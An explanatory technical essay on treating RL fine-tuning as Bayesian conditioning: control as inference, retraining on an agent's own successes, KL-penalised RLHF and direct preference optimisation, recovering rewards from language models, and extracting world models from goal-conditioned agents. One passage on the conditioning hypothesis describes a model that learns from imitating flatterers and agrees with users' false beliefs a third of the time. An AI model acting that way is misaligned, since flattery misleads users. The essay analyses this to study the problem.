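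The prediction is correct for runners who will choose their next branch at random, but the agent needed a prediction for a runner who will choose the way the agent will. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or more records of the same kind would not fix this, since the prediction contains no error. The low figure for going left in the two-step tree had the same cause.

A defender of control as inference can reply that 40% is the right answer to a different problem. Conditioning penalizes departures from the action prior. Always taking the good branch on the ridge carries a penalty of log 2, which is as bad as halving the chance of success. If every departure from habit took a runner that much effort, choosing the ridge 40% of the time would be right. But the race has no such penalty, so if the goal is only to finish, the random runners' habits should not affect the choice.

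Douglas and colleagues first measured incoherence as the KL divergence of the conditioned policy from the unconditioned one, summed over states. Karwowski and Douglas instead compare a policy with the results of following it. Let Q^π(s, a) be the log-probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its own policy π from then on. The comparison policy is

π^δ(a | s) ∝ exp(Q^π(s, a)/δ)

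where δ is a positive number that acts as a temperature. The incoherence of π is

κ_δ(π) = the expected sum over steps of KL(π ‖ π^δ)

with the average taken over the states that π visits. A policy is *coherent* if this is zero. For the runner, Q^π is log 1 for the ridge and log 0.75 for the forest. With δ equal to 1, the comparison policy takes the ridge 1/1.75, or 57%, of the time, and the incoherence is 0.059.

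Coherence is not the same as good performance, as Karwowski and Douglas stress. For example, a runner might always take the forest because they would take the wrong branch on the ridge. This runner predicts their own behaviour correctly and chooses well given that prediction, so their incoherence is zero, but they finish only 75% of the time.

### Retraining on one's own actions

The usual remedy is to let the agent act, train the predictor on the new records, and condition again. Each round multiplies the old policy by the success rates it achieved:

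new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × probability of success after a under the old π

In the race, the agent takes the good branch on the ridge from the first round onward. The odds of the ridge against the forest then grow by a factor of 4/3 each round. The last column gives the incoherence with δ equal to the temperature in the previous column.

| Rounds of conditioning | Takes the ridge | Succeeds | Equivalent temperature | Incoherence |
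|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random runners) | 50% | 62.5% | – | – |
| 1 | 40% | 85.0% | 1 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 47% | 86.8% | 1/2 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 54% | 88.6% | 1/3 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 90% | 97.5% | 1/10 | 0.018 |

Karwowski and Douglas show that two other procedures give the same sequence of policies in a deterministic world. One of them *folds the posterior into the reward*. The designer keeps the predictor trained on random runners, but adds the logarithm of the latest policy to the original reward:

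new r(s, a) = original r(s, a) + log π(a | s)

After the first round, this adds log 0.4 to the reward for choosing the ridge and log 0.6 to the reward for choosing the forest, and makes similar additions at the later forks. Conditioning the original predictor on this reward gives the ridge a probability of 47%, as retraining does.

The other procedure keeps the original predictor and lowers the temperature. Retraining for k rounds is the same as multiplying the original reward by k. When k is 2, the forest's success probability of 3/4 becomes 9/16, while the ridge's average stays at 1/2. The ridge again gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5625), or 47%.

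When the dynamics are stochastic, retraining still matches folding, but lowering the temperature gives a different result. A lower temperature changes the weight of each outcome before the calculation averages over chance, whereas retraining compounds the average. The difference is tiny in Karwowski and Douglas's example (41.0% against 41.2%) but larger in the gamble, where the agent takes the risk 82% of the time after five rounds of retraining and 98.7% of the time under exact conditioning at a temperature of 1/5.

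Karwowski and Douglas also state that each round of retraining raises the expected reward. For stochastic worlds, their proof shows only that each round raises the probability of success. With the exponential likelihood, the first round in the gamble raises that probability from 43.4% to 44.4% but lowers the average reward from −3 to −3.30. Further rounds lead to an agent that always gambles. By then, retraining has removed the agent's wrong assumption about its later choices but not its preference for risk.

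The linear rule avoids this. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, weight each action's probability by its expected return and prove that repeated updates converge to the best average return in a broad class of Markov decision processes, including stochastic ones. After ten rounds, the gambler plays safe 99.7% of the time. The theorem covers only actions that the initial policy sometimes takes, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. Convergence can also be slow. With the two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the policy needs 230 rounds to choose the better one 99% of the time. For problems with many steps, Brun and Sun could prove only a bound on the number of rounds that grows as a power of the desired accuracy, and that power may be arbitrarily large. They see an advantage in the slowness, because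 small changes keep learning stable.

### What moves from the goal into the prediction

Before retraining, the predictor gives a runner on the ridge an equal probability of taking either branch. The agent takes the good branch only because its predictions are conditioned on success. After a round of retraining, the predictor predicts the good branch even without that condition. The learned distribution now contains the information about which branch to take, which previously came from the goal condition.

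Training therefore changes how much of the agent's behavior is attributed to its predictor and how much to its goal. The policy that takes the ridge 47% of the time can be described as a retrained predictor with the original goal, as the original predictor with extra rewards for certain actions, or as the original predictor with a goal pursued at half the temperature. The agent behaves identically under all three descriptions. After many rounds of training, the predictor accounts for almost all of the agent's behavior, and conditioning on success barely changes what the agent does. The first measure of incoherence, the divergence between conditioned and unconditioned policies, then approaches zero.

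Success in the race means the same thing in every round of training, and whoever runs the training needs that fixed definition to label the new records. Someone could argue from this that the reward remains a separate part of the model. But the definition stays fixed only in the training process, and the trained model no longer depends on the goal in the same way.

Changing the goal makes this clear. If asked for a runner who ends in the chasm, the original predictor produces one who crosses the ridge and takes the wrong branch. After one round of exact retraining, no runner in the new records does this, so the request has no defined answer. Unless the designer keeps the old records, retraining for one goal removes some of the knowledge needed for another, even though none of the predictor's remaining predictions about the mountain are false.

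### Tests on small models

Douglas and colleagues observed a similar shift in a small Decision Transformer that learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games. They asked it to win against a random opponent, fine-tuned it on the resulting games, and repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the model moved first, its score rose over two rounds from 0.71 to 0.83 with the request to win, and from 0.57 to 0.77 without it. The model never moved second in the fine-tuning games. When it moved second in testing, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 with the request but stayed near 0.33 without it. Fine-tuning had thus made the model play more for a win even without the request, but mainly in the kind of game used for fine-tuning. When the model moved first, the divergence between its play with and without the request fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theory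 predicts a decline only in the limit.

Retraining can also correct beliefs about the world. In the same paper, a model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by watching experts who knew the code. The correct setting for five of the switches changed each time, and only the experts could see it. Because the experts never got these switches wrong, the model treated its own guesses as evidence that the guessed setting was correct. Earlier work by Ortega and colleagues calls this an *auto-suggestive delusion*. Fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, including the failures, reduced the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model still couldn't see the code.

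Evidence from larger systems is indirect. Laidlaw and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the action that is best if later actions are random is also best if they are optimal. The mountain race does not meet this condition. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that deep reinforcement learning may therefore approximate simple goal-conditioning. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* gives the simpler explanation that most such algorithms begin by exploring at random, so their early estimates describe a random agent, and learning is easy when those estimates already favor the right action.

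Developers of language models routinely fine-tune them on their own successful outputs, as Russo notes. In pure text generation, the dynamics are deterministic because each chosen token is added to the text, so incoherence could arise without lucky transitions. But better results after such training don't show that incoherence was the problem, because the model also learns which answers succeed. Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work, and Karwowski and Douglas checked their theorems only in toy environments. They propose training Decision Transformers on controlled records of games such as chess. A researcher could then calculate the best move both for a player who will continue like those in the records and for one who will continue like the model.

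## What counts as the reward in a fine-tuned language model

A language model fits easily into a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics just append the token to the text, so they contain no information about the world. Whatever the model has learned about geography or people is in the probabilities it gives to tokens, which are its policy. When developers fine-tune the model, its earlier policy becomes the action prior, so most of the model's knowledge of the world is in the prior.

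Developers don't want a model to repeat everything it has learned. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should learn about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The paper describes the usual remedy, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples to produce the reference model. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

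### The best policy is a posterior

Let x be a prompt, y a complete answer, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The last stage of training tries to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

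where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. The earlier proof for reward plus entropy carries over, with the reference model in place of the uniform prior. The objective equals

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

which is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this is mathematically the same proof that justifies variational inference. It assumes that training can adjust the whole distribution over texts, as it can when the model writes every token. If a search engine or a user writes part of the text, the dynamics involve chance again and the designer has to freeze them.

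The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and β as the temperature. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A has a reward of −1.39 (minus the natural logarithm of 4), B has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The likelihood of "this answer was optimal" is then 0.25 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.2 for each, so the tuned model should give each answer half the time.

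A program could produce the same split without any fine-tuning by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping every B but only a quarter of the As. Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and this kind of filtering as two ways of approximating the same posterior. An engineer can read the reward from the filter's rule, but a fine-tuned network that behaves identically needn't store the reward anywhere.

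Without the penalty, the best policy is to answer B every time. At a β of 0.1, the probability of B is already 99.9996%. In general, if one answer has the highest reward, the best policy without the penalty always gives that answer. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we would not want a model that writes only one text. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, story generation and computer code in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or less varied.

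Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward without the divergence leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They infer that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence. This is a good argument that developers want a distribution of answers and not a single best one. But someone still has to specify the target distribution, and the reward is one of its two factors in the formula above. It is separate from the other factor, the reference model, since one can replace the reward and keep the reference model.

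### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but comparing answers doesn't require it. In the model of human preferences they use, the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))), which depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the prompt term cancels. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, by raising the log-ratio of the preferred answer relative to the other's. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, this method, *direct preference optimisation*, did at least as well as existing ones at controlling sentiment, summarising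 and dialogue.

The subtitle of their paper claims that a language model is "secretly a reward model". The formula, however, contains two language models. In the example, the log-ratios are log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for A and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for B. The implied reward favours B by 1.39, which means that people would prefer B in 80% of comparisons. An observer who had only the tuned model would have to guess the reference model, and each guess implies a different reward:

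| Assumed reference model (A, B) | Implied advantage of B, β = 1 | Implied advantage of B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.29 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −1.39 | −0.14 |

The tuned model alone does not determine a unique reward. If it gives answers A and B equally often, the reward may have favored B and offset the reference model's tendency to answer A, or it may have favored neither answer. For any difference in reward between the two answers, some reference model would make this even split optimal.

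An observer who knows both the reference model and β is much less uncertain about the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 100 to the reward for every answer to a medical question would not change any answer, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. That term could matter if the model's answers influence what the user asks next.

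Even with a known reference model, the log-ratio measures only what changed after that model, which has usually been fine-tuned itself. Suppose the first row of the table describes the model before any fine-tuning and the second row describes it after training on good examples. Then the whole process favoured B by 2.94, of which the examples contributed 1.56 and RLHF 1.39 (the sum is off by 0.01 because of rounding). An observer has to decide which of these changes to count as the model's goal. If the good examples taught the model facts, part of the 1.56 is better described as knowledge.

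The log-ratio may also differ from what the developers rewarded. It matches the reward model's scores only if training reaches the optimum, and those scores are an estimate of what people want. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which human annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, which makes it doubtful that a single correct reward exists.

### Rewards read from a single predictor

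Several recent papers nevertheless derive a reward from a single language model, without a reference model. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) explains the mathematics most clearly. It proves that an *autoregressive* model, which predicts one token at a time, can be converted into an *energy-based* model, and vice versa. An energy-based model scores complete answers and gives each a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, as the posterior formula does.

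Suppose a model has to name a city, and gives "Rome" a probability of 0.4 and "New York" and "New Delhi" 0.3 each. Taking the score of each answer to be the logarithm of its probability, "Rome" has the highest score, −0.92 against −1.20. But the most probable first word is "New", at 60%. Its score as a next word is log(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.51, which combines the scores of both answers that begin with it. The score for a next token thus includes the soft value of the text that could follow. To recover the reward for the token itself, one subtracts that value:

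r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s′)

Here q is the network's *logits*, the raw scores that it exponentiates and rescales to get the token probabilities, and V(s′) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at the next step. This formula is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward.

Blondel and colleagues use this result to argue that a model trained only to predict the next token can plan ahead. They tested this on synthetic languages small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A network that scored whole answers and one that predicted tokens reached the same minimum loss, with similar learning curves. The proof assumes networks that can represent any function, and they acknowledge that a token predictor has the harder task of estimating the value of all possible continuations from the text so far. They show that the resulting error, measured as KL divergence, is at most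 twice the maximum answer length times the largest logit error. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and logit errors of up to 0.001, this guarantees only that the divergence is at most 2.

The conversion does not identify the model's goal. Adding 5 to the logits for both "York" and "Delhi" after "New" leaves every probability unchanged, but raises their rewards by 5 and lowers the reward for "New" by 5. This is potential-based shaping, with the arbitrary constants in the logits as potentials. *LC-ERD* (2026) removes the ambiguity by choosing the reward with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size, but this is a convention and gives no reason to think that the model's goal is the smallest reward consistent with its behaviour.

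The constants cancel when one adds up the rewards along an answer, which leaves

total reward = log π(y | x) + a term that depends only on the prompt

An answer's reward is therefore the logarithm of its probability, which is what Rafailov and colleagues' formula gives when β is 1 and the reference model assigns all complete answers the same probability. Under this description, the model's goal is to write what it already writes, as with the trivial estimator that fits any agent. The same exchange that turned the commuter's habit into a preference has moved the reference model's knowledge and habits into the "reward". Blondel and colleagues show that the reward becomes r + log π_ref when β is 1, which is −1.61 for both answers in the example with A and B.

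This reward can still be useful. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call it the *endogenous reward* and say that any model trained to predict the next token has it. They used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to choose the better of two answers in RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of two reward models trained on preferences and a method that prompts the same language model to judge the answers.

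| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard comparisons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Best trained reward model listed (Skywork) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Second-best trained reward model listed (Nemotron) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Prompting the model as a judge (generative verifier) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

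Its narrow lead over the trained models comes from chat. It did worse than both of them on maths and code, and no better than chance on the hard comparisons. By the formula above, the test measures how often the model assigns the better answer a higher probability. Since each extra token can only lower an answer's probability, the score may favour short answers. The model's developers had also already fine-tuned it to follow instructions, so some of its accuracy may come from that fine-tuning rather than from learning to predict internet text.

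Li and colleagues also found that the endogenous reward changes with the prompt. They gave the model instructions for four fields and tested it with each set on all four fields. It chose the preferred academic answer 77% of the time with academic instructions, but only 30% with entertainment instructions. The same weights can produce conflicting rewards, so the reward belongs to a network together with its prompt.

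In their last experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, to maximise its own endogenous reward. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, though they describe these results as initial. They attribute the improvement to recovering an underlying reward, and prove that the new policy's worst-case error grows in proportion to the length of the answer, while the original policy's grows with the square of the length. The theorem assumes that the writers of the training text were maximum-entropy optimisers. Because the comparison is between upper limits on the errors, it doesn't show that the new policy is better in any particular case.

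A simpler explanation is that the training shifted probability towards outputs the model already favoured. If the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model that supplies the reward, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Li and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the power is 101. Taken literally, this turns probabilities of 51% and 49% into 98% and 2%. Such a model makes fewer random slips, which improves its scores on mathematics benchmarks. In one of their examples, the original model drifted into nonsense partway through an answer, and the retrained one gave a short solution. They note that repeating the procedure would bring no further gain.

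Two other papers supply some of what the single-model approach leaves out. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on examples is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but it measures each token's reward relative to a baseline the researchers choose. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the outputs of a model trained with RLHF. The inference method's training objective penalises the inferred reward more heavily for ranking toxic text above harmless text than for the opposite mistake. This builds part of the expected goal into the method, so inferring a reward that is lower for toxic text would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

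### Rewards read from two models

In an earlier paper, *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) compare two models of a different kind. Diffusion models produce an image or a plan of movement by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the log-probability of the result rises fastest. Subtracting a base model's estimate from an expert model's gives the direction in which the log-ratio of their probabilities rises fastest. These directions determine the log-ratio up to a constant. Nuti and colleagues call it the *relative reward function* of the two models and prove that it is unique up to the constant if neither model makes errors. For real models, they train a third network to fit the differences between the two models' estimates.

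In the main experiment, the base models had learned from balls rolling between random points in four mazes, and 32 expert models had each learned from balls heading for one fixed goal. The extracted reward was highest at the true goal in 78% of cases. In simulated walking and running tasks, steering a weak base model with the extracted reward raised its average score from 27.8 to 32.4. Steering a better model that had played no part in the extraction raised its score from 71.4 to 78.8, which shows that the reward contains more than a description of the two original models.

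They also compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a version designed to avoid violent and hateful images. The extracted reward distinguished the two systems' outputs with over 90% accuracy, and the images with low rewards typically contained disturbing material. But the two systems have the same weights, because the safer version's designers changed only the procedure that draws images from the network. The reward correctly describes a difference between the systems that is not in either network. A reward recoverable from behaviour, given a reference model, may therefore be located outside the network.

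### Whether fine-tuning behaves like conditioning

The posterior formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Tomasz Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), therefore distinguishes the claim that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", which follows from the proof, from the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* of Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) defines this as the claim that RLHF in practice produces a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pre-trained distribution. If it is true, a fine-tuned assistant would still predict text, and its goal would be a condition on those predictions, such as that a careful expert wrote the answer.

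No one can test the hypothesis until someone specifies which reweightings of the reference model count as conditioning. If the reference model gives every output some probability, any tuned model equals the reference model multiplied by the exponential of some reward, because one can always define the reward as the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's. Even a model that had collapsed onto a single answer would fit this description approximately, with an extreme reward.

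Training with *verifiable rewards* provides a clear case. A program checks each answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Suppose a problem has a short correct solution and a long one, and the reference model usually gets it wrong:

| Objective | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
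| Penalty with β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Penalty with β = 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0.007% |
| Exact conditioning on a correct answer | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| No penalty | any share | the rest | 0% |

With pass-or-fail rewards, weakening the penalty brings the optimum closer to ordinary conditioning without causing collapse. Korbak and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never curse. The target distribution gives replies with curses zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. Likewise, if training on the mathematics problem works like conditioning, the short solution should remain three times as common as the long one.

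Without the KL penalty, the objective no longer determines this ratio, but the training method may. Retraining a model on its own successful answers, as in the mountain race, multiplies the probabilities of both correct solutions by the same factor, so it preserves the ratio on average. A basic policy-gradient step changes the ratio because it raises each answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability and its advantage over the average reward. Applied to a simple table of scores, it raises the short solution's score three times as much as the long one's, so the ratio shifts further towards the short solution, which was already more common. Whether unpenalised training behaves like conditioning therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

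*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) says that training with verifiable rewards harms a model's calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right. The theory suggests why. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a calibrated model gives its favoured answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, but can't tell which of these questions it gets wrong. Without a penalty, it gets the most reward by giving the favoured answer 100% of the time, though that answer is still right only 60% of the time. With the penalty at β = 0.1, the favoured answer's probability is 92%. After training, the probability reflects a decision about what to say rather than how sure the model is.

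Exact conditioning also harms calibration, so poorer calibration alone can't distinguish conditioning from collapse, even though it seems to count against the conditioning hypothesis. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each is right as often as the model gives it. The first answer then makes up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the correct answers. A model conditioned on success would give that answer 69% of the time, though it is right only 60% of the time. A very large change in calibration would still be hard to explain by a single round of conditioning.

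Jelassi and colleagues propose an alternative, training a model until the statistical features of its own text match those of correct completions. They report that the resulting model was as accurate as one trained with verifiable rewards and better at predicting text, though the method uses no reward or checking program. This supports Korbak and colleagues' view that a target distribution can replace a reward. The correct completions in the training data now define the goal, as the reward did before.

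Korbak and colleagues mention a finding by Bai and colleagues that the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and say that the Bayesian account has yet to explain it. The posterior formula can produce such a curve. If the rewards of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the posterior for a given β has an average reward that is higher by σ²/β and a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. The finding is thus what one would expect if training passed through a series of posteriors with a falling β. But it is weak evidence that training does so, because many other ways of changing a model slightly would also produce a gain proportional to the square root of the divergence.

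Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition their training has imposed, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out. Suppose 10% of the writers a model can imitate are experts and 5% are flatterers, and only these two groups give answers that the reward model scores highly. Conditioning on a high score makes the model imitate experts two thirds of the time and flatterers one third. The two groups may answer every training prompt identically. When a user later confidently states a false belief, the model will agree a third of the time, although no one rewarded it for agreeing with a falsehood.

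## Telling goals from world-knowledge inside trained agents

Researchers who can read and edit a network's internal numbers can look for its goal there, without waiting for its behavior to show whether it imitates experts or flatterers.

### What would count as separation

Suppose an engineer edits the neural network that controls a delivery robot. The robot's goal and its map are separate inside the network if the engineer can change either one while the other stays the same. After an edit to the goal, the robot should drive to a new address and navigate as well as before. After an edit to the map that closes a bridge, it should find another way to the old address. Both changes should hold in situations the engineer didn't use to find the edit, such as new starting points. Otherwise the edit may only have triggered a memorised route.

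The robot's destination alone doesn't show which kind of edit the engineer made. A robot that drives to the station may have a new target address, or it may have the old one and falsely believe it is at the station. Direction of fit suggests that, on arrival, a robot with a false belief should notice its mistake and drive on, whereas a robot with a new goal should stop.

### What the architecture decides

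Some agents keep goals and world-knowledge in separate parts by design. Those in the Dreamer family learn a world model that compresses each observation into a short internal description and predicts how an action will change that description. One output of the model reconstructs the observation, and another predicts the reward. A designer can replace the reward output and keep the rest of the model. But He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) point out in *What model does MuZero learn?* that Dreamer agents learn their policy entirely from experience that the model generates. The policy network, which picks the actions, has therefore adapted to the old reward and doesn't keep goals separate from knowledge, so the designer has to train it again on generated experience with the new reward.

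*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead using the true rules of the game, but MuZero searches ahead using a model it has learned. One part of its network turns the current state into a list of numbers. A second part predicts how an action will change those numbers and what reward will follow, and a third predicts the value and the policy from them. The network is trained only to predict reward, value and policy, not to reconstruct observations. The model therefore has to represent a fact about the world only if the fact helps to predict one of the three.

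Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe what such a model needs to get right. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result in every state for

E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

whenever the action a comes from one of the policies and v is one of the functions. Each model supplies its own rewards and its own probabilities for the next state s′.

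For example, suppose an action leads to room A, B or C with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the rooms have values of 0, 1 and 2. The average value is 1, and a model in which the action always leads to room B gives the same average. If the goal changes so that room C is worth 1 and the other rooms 0, the true average is 0.25, but the model gives 0. The agent would not try the action, although its model had never caused a mistake under the old goal.

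Changing the goal while holding the knowledge fixed is therefore not enough for such an agent, because the old goal determined which knowledge it acquired. Rawat calls this kind of model a task-relevant misspecification. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains. In a world with ten states and four actions, the dynamics contain 360 free numbers. If the policies together cover every action, five independent value functions leave at most 200 of these numbers undetermined, and ten leave none.

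MuZero is trained for value equivalence only indirectly. He et al. cite a proof in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on how far a model departs from one form of value equivalence. They tested how close trained agents come to value equivalence, using 30 agents in each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 in the video game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic.

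The models predicted rewards over a few steps almost perfectly when the agent followed its own policy. The errors grew with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps that training covered. They were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely took. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents later learned.

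He and colleagues then had the program search in the model without guidance from its learned policy. This worked much worse than the same search with the true dynamics in Cart Pole, and it failed completely in the other two environments. Guidance from the policy helped, partly because it limited the search to actions whose results the model could predict. MuZero's knowledge is thus most reliable near its current policy, which depends on its goal.

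These tests changed the policy but not the reward, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen under a new goal. The errors may come from the training data, which was mostly the agent's own behaviour, rather than from the choice of what to predict. He et al. suspect that a model trained to reconstruct observations would generalise better from limited data, but left this for future work. The task matters too, since *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero learned better internal states in board games than in Atari games.

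### Recovering the dynamics by varying the goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea that an agent that has to achieve many different goals needs a model that suits more than one of them. The agent receives a goal as an input and acts in an environment with finitely many states, where it can reach any state from any other. A goal is either a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such series. The *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest attainable probability.

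Suppose an observer wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer offers the agent two goals and lets it pursue either. Both require it to keep returning to s and to take action a there ten times. The agent achieves one goal if the result is s′ at most r times, and the other if it is s′ more than r times. The agent has to commit itself with its first action. If the true probability is 0.3, the chances of success are as follows:

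| r | At most r times | More than r times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than r |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most r |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

An optimal agent changes its choice when r reaches 3. It would do this for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the observer learns that the probability lies in that range. With 100 trials, the range would narrow to between 0.296 and 0.306. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the complete dynamics.

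An imperfect agent may change its choice too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is still at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.3, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.068. With a failure rate of 50% and a depth of 10,001, it is at most 0.009. An agent that often fails must therefore still have accurate knowledge if it can pursue very long goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% allow an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

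The goals also have to extend more than one step ahead. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to produce it, but not the probability that the action will succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

Varying the goal works where watching one policy fails because the observer chooses the goals and so already knows them. In the earlier count, a single policy supplied 30 numbers for 401 unknowns, but here each new goal adds another choice to observe. The two options differ only in how often one event happens, so the point at which the agent switches between them depends on the probability of that event. This procedure infers the dynamics from the policy and the goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the dynamics.

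The procedure assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. Suppose an agent likes s′ for its own sake, and chooses "more than r times" unless that is less than half as likely to succeed as the alternative. With ten trials, it changes its choice when r reaches 4, and the observer, mistaking this preference for a belief, concludes that the probability is between 0.36 and 0.45. With 100 trials, the estimate falls to about 0.32. With more trials, the two options tend to differ more in their chance of success, so a mild preference makes less difference to the agent's choices.

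The recovered model is also a model of the real environment, because Richens and colleagues measure the agent's success there. If we instead assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers what the agent believes, even if those beliefs are false.

A simplified procedure was tested on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records could pursue deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the extraction still worked because they did well on average. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is far simpler than any in which one would need such a method.

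Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to partially observed environments. For random agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Some limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals can get at least half the best success rate without its choices revealing anything about the environment.

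Agents that condition exactly on success also choose at random, but how often they make each choice is informative. If the two opening actions have equal prior probability, such an agent picks each goal with a probability equal to its chance of success. It would choose "at most 3 times" in 65% of cases, and only a true probability of 0.3 produces that figure.

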